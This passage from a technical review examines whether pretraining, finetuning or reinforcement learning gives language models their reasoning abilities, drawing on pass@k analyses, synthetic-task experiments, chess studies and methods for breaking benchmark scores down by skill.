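Early exposure to worked reasoning may help partly by preparing a model for the form of its later training, so some of the remaining gap may not be a lack of ability. The model without early reasoning data averaged 47.1 percent on MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro before finetuning, but 38.9 percent after finetuning and reinforcement learning. The model with both collections rose from 54.5 to 64.9 percent. The test settings changed between the stages, but either post-training damaged what the first model knew, or the model had trouble using that knowledge while writing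 out long answers.

The advantage also depended on the skill. On four tests of commonsense, school science and reading comprehension, the models averaged between 75.6 and 76.8 percent before finetuning, whether or not their pretraining included reasoning data. In mathematics, the diverse collection raised the average from 47.2 to 75.6 percent. This matches the earlier evidence that commonsense comes mostly from ordinary text and doesn't need worked solutions.

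### Diversity early and quality late

In pretraining, the diverse collection was better than the curated one by about 9 points. In finetuning, the curated collection was better. Models pretrained on reasoning data averaged 45.0 percent after finetuning on the curated collection and 31.5 percent after finetuning on the diverse one. Doubling the diverse finetuning data left the overall average almost unchanged and lowered the mathematics score by 4.9 points. Akter and colleagues recommend diverse data for pretraining and high-quality data for finetuning.

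The pretraining comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, however. The 1.2 million curated examples would have to average about 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens without repetition. The model must have seen them many times, so repetition could explain some of their smaller benefit.

Much of what the team calls quality in finetuning data seems to be answer length. When they kept only diverse examples with answers longer than 4,096 tokens, the average score rose from 32.8 to 42.7 percent, and the mathematics score from 28.4 to 61.0. Long worked answers evidently suit hard mathematics problems, but the instruction-following score fell from 57.6 to 39.9.

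*ZGCM-1* reports a similar trade-off. Removing about half of the candidate finetuning examples raised the average of six benchmarks from 67.8 to 68.8. One of the six, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, gained 10.1 points, so the other five must have lost about 4 points in total. The paper also reports that too much long reasoning made the model worse at following instructions.

Adding the curated collection to the diverse one made no difference to the average before finetuning, but raised the average after finetuning by 4.3 points. Akter and colleagues also describe this effect as latent, suggesting that high-quality pretraining data can create a potential that only finetuning activates. A simpler explanation is that this model was finetuned on examples from a collection it had already seen. Finetuning on different high-quality data would help to decide between the two explanations.

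### Problems at the edge of competence

Training a model from scratch on web text still exposes it to an unknown amount of reasoning. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this by training models with 100 million parameters entirely on synthetic word problems and controlling how many arithmetic operations each problem needed. For example, if one zoo has 2 elephants and another has three times as many, finding the total takes two operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the result were right.

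Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The base model could sometimes solve problems with 11 to 14 operations if it had 128 attempts, but almost never those with 15 to 20. The team then used reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges:

- **On problems like those in pretraining,** reinforcement learning made a single attempt more likely to succeed but didn't raise pass@128. This is what elicitation should look like.
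- **On harder problems,** pass@128 rose consistently when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, by up to 42 percent. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or too hard.

Zhang and colleagues call the middle range the model's edge of competence. Problems in this range are hard enough to teach the model something, but it solves them often enough to earn some reward. By the practical definition of acquisition, the improvement on problems with 15 to 20 operations is a new ability, since 128 attempts had almost never produced a correct answer. But the model already had the atomic skills and learned to compose them into longer solutions.

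Another experiment varied how much pretraining covered the atomic skills in a second setting, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo. Pretraining included problems of every length in the first setting but only two-operation problems in the second. When the second setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of pretraining, the skills didn't transfer during reinforcement learning, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems came from that setting. At 1 percent, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in the second setting. Its correct solutions to the longer problems were also structured less like the ones it had seen in the first setting, which suggests that it wasn't only copying them.

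The team then tested how to divide a fixed amount of compute between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to generate its own attempts. By the team's formula, one problem with six attempts uses about as much compute as 20,000 tokens of mid-training. Single-attempt accuracy on problems with 11 to 14 operations was highest when reinforcement learning got 20 percent of the compute and mid-training got the rest. For problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving reinforcement learning 80 percent worked better. On these hardest problems, combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 percent.

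These results explain how studies of real models can disagree about whether post-training adds abilities, since the answer depends on what pretraining covered. The exact thresholds probably won't transfer to models trained on the web, which have seen much more than one family of arithmetic problems. Also, 1 percent of a corpus is a large share for any single skill.

### Skills that a short finetuning stage may not supply

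*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) argues that base models lack some basic skills and that a short post-training stage can't add them. One test gives the birth years of three people and, for each of three others, names which of the first three was born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of the others. Guessing among the three years would score 33 percent. After training on 1 trillion tokens of filtered web text, nearly all of Allen-Zhu's models, which had up to 8 billion parameters, scored within 5 points of that. The 8B transformers did better, at about 50 percent, but most of this advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

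The claim about post-training is based on Allen-Zhu's earlier experiments, not on finetuning these models. In one, a model pretrained only on error-free mathematics solutions had not learned to correct mistakes. Finetuning it with LoRA did not teach it to, and full finetuning worked only when it lasted about as long as pretraining. In another, models could recall facts but struggled to compare or classify them without first writing them down. Allen-Zhu therefore recommends mixing simple multihop examples into pretraining from early on, and describes adding such skills later as "costly, though not impossible".

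LoRA failed here but succeeded in Snell and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps a small change to the weights is enough when pretraining has nearly produced a skill, but not when the skill is missing. If so, the amount of change a model needs could help distinguish elicitation from acquisition. But this is only a hypothesis, because the two studies used different models and tasks. Another reason for caution is that fewer than 3,000 finetuning examples greatly improved Llama 3 8B's multihop answers to the news questions, where the model could write out the intermediate step.

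*ZGCM-1* tests the same idea on a full-sized model. It compares checkpoints from the end of pretraining and from several points in mid-training, after giving each the same brief finetuning. Mid-training used about 600 billion tokens, with much more worked reasoning and instruction data than pretraining.

| Benchmark | Pretraining, then brief finetuning | Pretraining and mid-training, then brief finetuning |
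|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.83% | 74.12% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.29% | 73.78% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 29.57% | 72.64% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.17% | 72.63% |

The same finetuning data produced a much better model after mid-training, so the data can't be the only source of the ability. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the developers trained the final checkpoint on the finetuning data three times and the others twice. They describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not as a matched experiment. The extra pass seems unlikely to explain the whole 38-point gain in mathematics, but it could explain some of it.

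Brief finetuning also seems not to bring out everything the pretrained model knew. In the direct tests during pretraining, the last few checkpoints averaged 59.5 percent on MMLU, about 15 points more than the pretrained model scored after brief finetuning, although the two tests may have used different questions and prompts. Part of the apparent gain from mid-training may therefore come from making the model easier to finetune. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) proposes a similar split between the later stages. In its experiments with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a minimal amount of supervised finetuning was enough to teach the form of a reasoned answer, and the reasoning itself improved during reinforcement learning.

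## What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts, so the model must already succeed at least occasionally. Researchers disagree about how much the training can add beyond that. If a model already solves a kind of problem now and then, reinforcement learning seems mostly to make it succeed more often. Reinforcement learning can also sometimes teach a model to combine steps it can already carry out individually, even when it almost never finishes the whole problem, provided that a few attempts succeed.

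### Success over many attempts

Most studies of this question use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that finds a solution in 2 percent of its tries has about a 73 percent chance of finding it at least once in 64 tries.

Testers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the c correct ones and estimate

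$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k answers, chosen from the n, that contain no correct answer. If 4 of 200 answers are correct, the estimate for k = 64 is 79 percent, while putting c/n, or 2 percent, into the first formula gives 73 percent. Another batch of 200 might contain two correct answers or seven, but over many batches the estimates average out to the true value. Using c/n in the first formula would give too low a figure on average.

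Suppose training raises the success rate on this problem from 2 to 60 percent. Pass@1 rises by 58 points, but pass@256 was already above 99 percent and barely changes. A gain that disappears at large k therefore looks like elicitation, while one that persists suggests the model can now do something that was practically out of reach. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found both patterns in their edge-of-competence experiments, depending on how hard the problems were.

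### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared how well models solved mathematics, programming and image problems before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base models, without supervised finetuning first. The team sampled up to 1,024 answers per problem.

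The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The table shows percentage scores from a run in which the team trained Qwen2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on other problems.

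| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

MATH500 is a weak test of new abilities, because the base model could already solve 96 percent of its problems within 256 attempts each. Omni-MATH left much more room for improvement, but pass@256 fell there too. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no solved examples in the prompt, so some of the large gain at k = 1 probably came from learning the answer format.

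The trained models also solved few problems that their starting models had not. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one group of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Guessing can inflate such counts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could guess, then read its solutions to the hardest of the rest. These were seven problems that it solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. For five of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning, and a sixth was unclear.

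However, their standard for valid reasoning was fairly lenient. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The method is sound, but the answer is right only because the two errors cancel. The programming results showed the same overall pattern and are less open to this objection, since a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

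Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can find, because there are so many possible answers that attempts unlike the model's usual ones almost always fail and earn no reward. Training also makes a model's answers less varied, which reduces the benefit of extra attempts. But a trained model still solved fewer problems than the base model when both had many attempts at each one, after its sampling was made more random to match the base model's variety.

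By contrast, a 7B Qwen model outperformed its base model at every k tested after supervised finetuning on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. This fits Li and Liu's point about examples from a stronger model.

### Which habits reinforcement learning amplifies

Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the synthetic mathematics and code in its pretraining data, so it is hard to trace the sources of a trained Qwen model's behaviour. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of data. The mixtures included up to three collections of solved mathematics problems. Solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 were written as code, in recognizably different styles, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 were in ordinary language, so the team could tell which collection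 each of a model's answers resembled.

After pretraining on all three, a 150-million-parameter model answered school word problems in a mixture of styles. Reinforcement learning made it answer almost entirely in the TinyGSM style within one pass through the training problems, and most of its accuracy gain came at the same time. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training.

A change of style can produce such a gain. Suppose that a model answers 30 percent of problems by writing code and the rest in words, and that it gets 40 percent of its code answers right but only 10 percent of its word answers. Its overall accuracy is 19 percent. If it always writes code, its accuracy rises to 40 percent, although it has become no better at either method. It may also no longer solve some problems that it could only solve in words, which would lower pass@k at large k.

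Reinforcement learning usually favoured the most accurate answer style, but not always. One model, pretrained on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1, gave 62 percent of its answers in that dataset's style and 28 percent in the TinyGSM style before reinforcement learning, then switched to the TinyGSM style. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the model ended up using that style instead, even though its TinyGSM answers had been more accurate, and its overall accuracy fell. The outcome also depended on model size, with the larger models generally ending up answering in ordinary language.

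Changing style can't explain the whole gain. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM also improved, and models trained on school problems did better on competition problems that weren't part of that training. The experiments show that pretraining strongly affects which behaviour reinforcement learning amplifies, but reinforcement learning may also improve a model's reasoning within a single style.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four broader habits of reasoning: checking results, backtracking when an approach fails, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that already had these habits gained more from reinforcement learning. After a small amount of finetuning to encourage the habits, other models also gained a lot from reinforcement learning. In such cases, the score rises during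 reinforcement learning, but part of the gain is due to the earlier finetuning.

### Learning to combine operations

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new skills comes from an artificial task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) separately taught a Llama 3.1 model individual functions that transform strings of text before reinforcement learning began. For example, f might reverse a string and g might repeat its last letter, so f turns "abc" into "cba", and applying g to the result gives "cbaa".

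Reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to combine them. When the training problems required combining functions, the model learned to handle pairs it had never seen and chains of more than two functions. This ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's atomic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

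Yuan and colleagues argue that the gap between base and trained models closes at large k only on tasks where the base model is already fairly good. This is a reasonable objection to tests such as MATH500, but it applies less to Omni-MATH, where the base model still failed on 31 percent of problems after 256 attempts.

Several other studies separate the parts of a task from their combination, with mixed results:

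- **Algebra.** In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts. This worked only if supervised finetuning had included two-part examples. A model that could solve every part but had seen no combinations gained nothing.
- **Other mathematics.** *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69 percent on each, but almost always failed when a problem required both.
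- **Programming.** *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested programs that simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 60 to 70 percent of problems with new combinations, such as a box that both moves and rotates. The paper suggests that this is easier because a program can often combine two pieces of code without a new line of reasoning.
- **Countdown.** The model must reach a target number using given numbers and arithmetic. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models learned to use more numbers and to build expressions with structures they hadn't seen in training. They mastered balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones such as a − (b × (c + d)).

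Training on combinations of skills seems to be more useful than training on the skills separately. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills did little to improve performance on combined tasks. None of this explains why Yuan and colleagues' model learned to combine skills without worked examples of combinations and the model in *Select and Improve* did not. Yuan and colleagues' model must have produced some correct combinations by itself, or it would have earned no reward for them.

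### Building shortcuts

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a task in which a program could check every step. They pretrained a small model from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of letters. Three of the rules allow "nd" to become "q", "iq" to become "s", and "qs" to become "a". To reduce "ndiq" to "a", the model can apply one rule at a time:

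$$\text{ndiq}\;\to\;\text{qiq}\;\to\;\text{qs}\;\to\;\text{a}.$$

The model can also save steps by going directly from "nds" to "a", which merges two successive rules, or from "ndiq" to "qs", which applies two independent rules at once. Pretraining contained only single-rule steps. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward if its output had the right format and ended in the right letter. It had only 256 tokens for its answer, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

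With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 62.5 percent of the problems at the first level of difficulty, 18.75 percent at the second, 6.25 percent at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems at these levels in 16 attempts. During this training, it first got better at applying single rules. Valid steps that merged rules overtook single-rule steps after about 12,500 iterations, and the model increasingly reused shortcuts it had found earlier.

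The team also tried rejection finetuning, which samples answers, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. This worked faster at first but then levelled off, partly because it also taught the model invalid steps that happened to appear in successful answers. Reinforcement learning compares successes with failures on the same problem. If n of G attempts succeed, and a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures, the direction of the update depends on

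$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose that four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid step appears in two of the successes and three of the failures. The step's frequency in successes minus its frequency in failures is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning makes the step less common. Rejection finetuning would reinforce the step because it trains only on the successes.

The pretrained model might have solved more of the hard problems with a higher token limit, so reinforcement learning may have taught it a shorter method rather than how to solve problems it couldn't solve at all. Still, the shortcuts were valid procedures that had not appeared in its training data.

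For the shortcuts to emerge reliably, the pretraining data had to include not just the individual rules but also frequent runs of several reductions in a row. Another model was pretrained on about as many reductions, but they were more scattered, and it developed far fewer shortcuts.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which they trained to simplify logical circuits. They hid the names of the logical operations and used supervised finetuning to teach the model to remove one operation at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at four levels of difficulty, out of 40 at each level, within 16 attempts per problem. Before reinforcement learning, the finetuned model rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts.

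The trained model had learned, for example, that "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" simplifies to X, because the part in brackets is always false. It applied this shortcut correctly in seven of nine suitable circuits, although training had never required it. But in 11 opportunities, it never simplified "(X and Y) or X" to X, which is another standard simplification. The new skill extended to similar cases but not to logical simplification in general. Hiding the names also doesn't remove what Qwen3 had learned about logic in pretraining, so the evidence for new procedures is stronger in the letter task.

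### Reinforcement learning before pretraining has finished

If reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model can already do, it should achieve little early in pretraining. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues tested this in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026). They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, about 20 percent of them high-quality mathematics, and applied reinforcement learning, supervised finetuning or both to checkpoints saved along the way.

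After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised the share of GSM8K word problems that the model solved in one attempt from about 2 to 18 percent. From 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone worked about as well as supervised finetuning followed by reinforcement learning. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, however, some repeats of the reinforcement learning failed to improve the model, and the reported scores come from the runs that worked.

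Reinforcement learning raised pass@32 when applied directly, but lowered it slightly when applied after supervised finetuning on the same problems. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing other researchers found results largely from the earlier finetuning.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues' mathematics models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning and still fell behind at large k. So did Zhao and colleagues' models, which had learned from many solved problems in pretraining. Perhaps the outcome depends on how much a model has already learned from similar solutions, at any earlier stage. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, so they might have missed a base model that catches up with more. Yue and colleagues mostly used Qwen models, which may be unusual because they can improve even when the rewards are random.

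Supervised finetuning improved with more varied examples, and with about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, it beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than supervised finetuning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining substantially increased the gain from reinforcement learning, but quadrupling the model's size did not.

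### Varying both stages in chess

Researchers can vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess with a manageable amount of compute. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on chess games between people. They then finetuned the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and trained them with reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was correct. The main comparison covered 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning.

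More reinforcement learning consistently raised pass@1, but for all except the smallest models in this comparison, pass@16 stayed nearly flat or fell slightly. Extra pretraining often did more for pass@16. The team summarized the pass@1 results as

$$R=f(L)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where R is the score, L is the pretraining loss, N is the model's size, T is the number of pretraining tokens and C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. The constant C_ref is a reference amount of computing power. Lower loss predicted a higher final score, and models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning. When the team repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model and mathematics problems, they found the same pattern.

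According to the fitted formula, reinforcement learning should get a larger share of the computing power as the total increases, from about 20 percent for a 50-million-parameter model to 28 percent for a 680-million-parameter model. Even at the larger size, most should go to pretraining.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the finetuned model's preferences. If it did, the probability of each move would follow

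$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a)^{\alpha},$$

with the same α above 1 everywhere. This would make the favourite move more dominant but never change the ranking. The formula fitted only moderately well. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it more often lifted a correct move from a probability below 5 percent into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong favourite. These opposite effects help to explain why pass@16 changed so little.

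A move with a probability just below 5 percent isn't really new to the model. But if a puzzle requires three moves in a row that each have a probability of 4 percent, the model has only about a 1 in 16,000 chance of producing the complete solution. Making each move somewhat more likely can therefore make the complete solution likely enough for the model to find.

### Whole solutions and separate parts

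Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on the state of the model before it starts. Qu proposes two measurements for each problem:

- **Full-solution support** is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Pass@k at the largest practical k gives an estimate.
- **Atomic primitive coverage** is how reliably the model performs each required operation when the test asks for that operation alone. The least reliable operation sets the score.

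If a model often solves both the whole problems and their parts, reinforcement learning should amplify its existing solutions. If it can do the parts but rarely the whole, the difficulty is in combining them. If it rarely succeeds at either, it probably needs other training first. If it solves whole problems but fails on the parts, this suggests that the tester chose the wrong parts or tested them badly.

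The first measurement has some theoretical support. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that post-training depends on how much probability a pretrained model gives to good answers, and that next-token prediction tends to increase it. The paper also argues that pretraining loss can predict later performance poorly. The chess results show that loss can still predict it well when the models share the same kind of data and training.

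Qu tested the two measurements with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, F turns 58213 into 82135, and G turns that into 12135. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, followed by the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only completely correct solutions. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems.

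| Supervised training | F alone | G alone | Pass@1, before → after | Pass@64, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 100 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 100 | 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 97 | 0 | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 |
| F and G | 100 | 100 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 100 | 100 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 100 | 100 | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |

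The model that had mastered both operations separately gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because it never combined them successfully and so earned no reward. Mistakes on individual operations can't explain this failure, since a model that got each one right 99 percent of the time would complete a chain of four about 96 percent of the time. After training on 100 worked examples that combined the operations, the model succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then helped considerably. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

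Gemma-3-1B seemed to be an exception. After training on F and G separately, it also solved none of the test problems, yet reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6 percent. Qu later found that before reinforcement learning, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 20,000 attempts, which was enough for reinforcement learning to build on. At this rate, we would expect fewer than one success in the 9,600 attempts on the test problems, so a score of zero was not surprising.

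The model in the third row of the table had learned G only from worked combinations, and it got G wrong every time it was asked to perform it alone. But every test problem included G, so the model must have performed it correctly in the problems it solved. All three models showed this pattern after the same training, scoring 0 or 1 percent on G alone. Testing a skill in isolation can therefore miss it if a model has learned to use it only as part of a longer solution.

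Full-solution support predicted the gains much better than the tests of separate operations. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether those tests add any predictive power. But the worked combinations were much more useful when the model already knew both operations. After 300 of them, Qwen3 solved 75.1 percent of problems in one attempt if it had first learned F and G separately, but only 0.3 percent if it had first learned F alone.

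Qu's results suggest why earlier studies disagreed. Yue and colleagues mostly tested problems that the base models could already solve within a few hundred attempts, so reinforcement learning could do little except make those solutions more likely. The models in *Select and Improve* and in Yuan and colleagues' study all had the component skills, but perhaps only Yuan's models sometimes combined them correctly before reinforcement learning. Neither study was designed to test this explanation.

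### Planning, execution and verification

The parts of Qu's task are easy to identify, but a mathematics problem also requires the model to decide which steps to take. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between planning (choosing the steps), execution (carrying them out correctly) and verification (finding and fixing mistakes). In the cafeteria problem from the introduction, the plan is to subtract the apples used and add those bought, and execution is doing both calculations correctly.

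Qin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mainly improved execution on problems the model already knew how to approach. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model could plan a solution to most MATH-500 problems, so better execution was enough to raise its score. On less familiar problems, poor planning limited performance, and reinforcement learning did not overcome this limit, which they call a "coverage wall".

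Results on problems that require a new approach support the same conclusion. In *OMEGA*, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a strategy unlike those in training. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, models combined familiar kinds of movement but almost never handled qualitatively new ones. The chess models learned to consider more candidate moves but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations longer than five moves. Reinforcement learning can produce new combinations and shortcuts, but these studies provide little evidence that it produces entirely new approaches. They mostly used small models and short training runs, and much larger runs might produce different results.

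### What this leaves unknown about other skills

Almost all of this evidence comes from mathematics, programming and artificial tasks, where a program can check the answers, so it tells us very little about commonsense, entailment or analogy. Bansal and colleagues tested their models on six general benchmarks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics left these scores essentially unchanged, while supervised finetuning lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. These results don't show what reinforcement learning would do if the training problems required commonsense.

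Entailment is difficult to study in the same way because there are only three possible labels. Random guessing would produce the right one at least once in 16 attempts more than 99 percent of the time, so pass@k would be almost meaningless unless someone also checked the reasoning. Five-option commonsense questions have nearly the same problem, since guessing would succeed within 16 attempts 97 percent of the time.

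Letter-string analogies would suit these methods better, because the problems have many possible answers and a program can check them. Researchers could compare base and trained models on these problems at large k, but none of these studies did. Code-davinci-002 solved many of them without instruction tuning, so reinforcement learning may mostly amplify that ability in similar models, though this is a guess. Qu's second measurement would be harder to apply, because there is no agreed list of the separate operations in recognizing an analogy, judging entailment or finding the best explanation for an event.

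## How benchmark scores are broken down by skill

To measure a skill, researchers must decide which test items require it. They use labels from people or language models, statistical patterns in scores, or a mixture of these. These breakdowns can help people choose models and training data. They are less helpful for working out in which training stage a model learned a skill, because the skill names depend so much on judgement. A comparison of 81 base models with their instruction-tuned versions found clear differences mostly in how well the models follow instructions.

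### Labels from people

In the simplest method, someone who knows the tests labels each one with the skill it mainly requires. A model's score for a skill is its average over the tests with that label. ALERT's test labels began this way, in Super-NaturalInstructions. Contributors to BIG-bench, another large public collection, attach keywords such as "logical reasoning" to their tasks.

Researchers can easily label the same test differently, even within one paper. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), one cognitive scientist on the team assigned the labels for 27 tests. The paper labels bAbI a test of deductive reasoning, while ALERT counted its bAbI dataset as spatial. The difference may partly arise because bAbI includes several kinds of question. The paper also labels HellaSwag, a test of plausible continuations, "domain knowledge"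 in its list of tests but calls it a commonsense reasoning task in the text.

Giving each test a single label also ignores differences between its items. Burnell and colleagues labelled MMLU "mixed" because some of its exam subjects mainly require knowledge and others mainly require reasoning. Labelling each item separately would avoid this, but it takes much more work.

### Labels from a language model

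Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models*, avoided the cost of human labelling by having GPT-4o label about 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks combine images with questions. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o writes a solution to the item in steps, each using a single skill.
2. After each step, it names the skill at several levels of detail. For a question about sheet music, the names might go from "perception" through "visual recognition" and "symbol identification" to "treble clef recognition".
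3. A program collects the names and groups the items that share one. The researchers call each group a skill-slice.
4. The researchers calculate the accuracy of any model they want to study on each slice.

Labeling the items by skill produced about 128,000 different skill names, of which 278 applied to at least 100 items each. Three leading models of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had overall accuracies within 0.4 percent of one another, but their accuracies on individual skills differed by up to 20 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro was on average 18 percent more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19 percent less accurate at applying constitutional law.

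The largest gaps are probably somewhat exaggerated. A score of 60 percent on 100 items has a standard error of about 5 points, so some large differences will appear by chance among hundreds of slices. But Gemini's weak slices were nearly all about law and its strong ones about mathematics and science, a pattern that random error wouldn't produce.

To check GPT-4o's skill labels, Moayeri and colleagues mixed them with randomly chosen skills and had three models mark which were relevant to each item. The models marked 94.1 percent of GPT-4o's labels as relevant, and people marked 95.7 percent in a smaller check. The labels were about as relevant for items GPT-4o answered wrongly as for those it answered correctly. In one example, it misread two musical notes but still listed the right skills.

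These checks can't detect skills that GPT-4o left out. They also don't show that a different solution would require the same skills. Writing an equation and trying out numbers both work for many word problems, so a label taken from a solution that uses one method may not fit a model that uses the other.

Even with perfect labels, a low score on a slice may reflect weakness in a different skill, because most items require several. If most questions about charts also require long division, a model that can't divide will seem bad at reading charts. Moayeri and colleagues therefore turned single solution steps into separate questions, such as "What are the notes?", and asked each question five times. Models gave inconsistent answers more often on skills with low slice accuracy (r = −0.675). This only partly supports the slice scores, because a model can also give the same wrong answer five times.

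### Factors in a table of scores

Factor analysis requires no skill labels at the start. The researcher takes a table of many models' scores on many tests and looks for groups of tests on which the same models do well. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Word problems | Algebra | Summaries | Passage questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 75 | 88 |
| B | 78 | 74 | 45 | 62 |
| C | 42 | 30 | 77 | 84 |
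| D | 40 | 34 | 43 | 58 |

Models A and B do well on both mathematics tests, while A and C do well on both reading tests. Scores on word problems and algebra have a correlation of 0.99, as do scores on summaries and passage questions. Correlations between a mathematics test and a reading test are close to zero, ranging from −0.10 to 0.20. We can therefore reproduce most of the table with two numbers per model, one for each pair of tests. These numbers are the model's scores on two factors.

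In general, the method assumes that

$$z_{ij}=\sum_{c}\theta_{ic}\,\lambda_{jc}+\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

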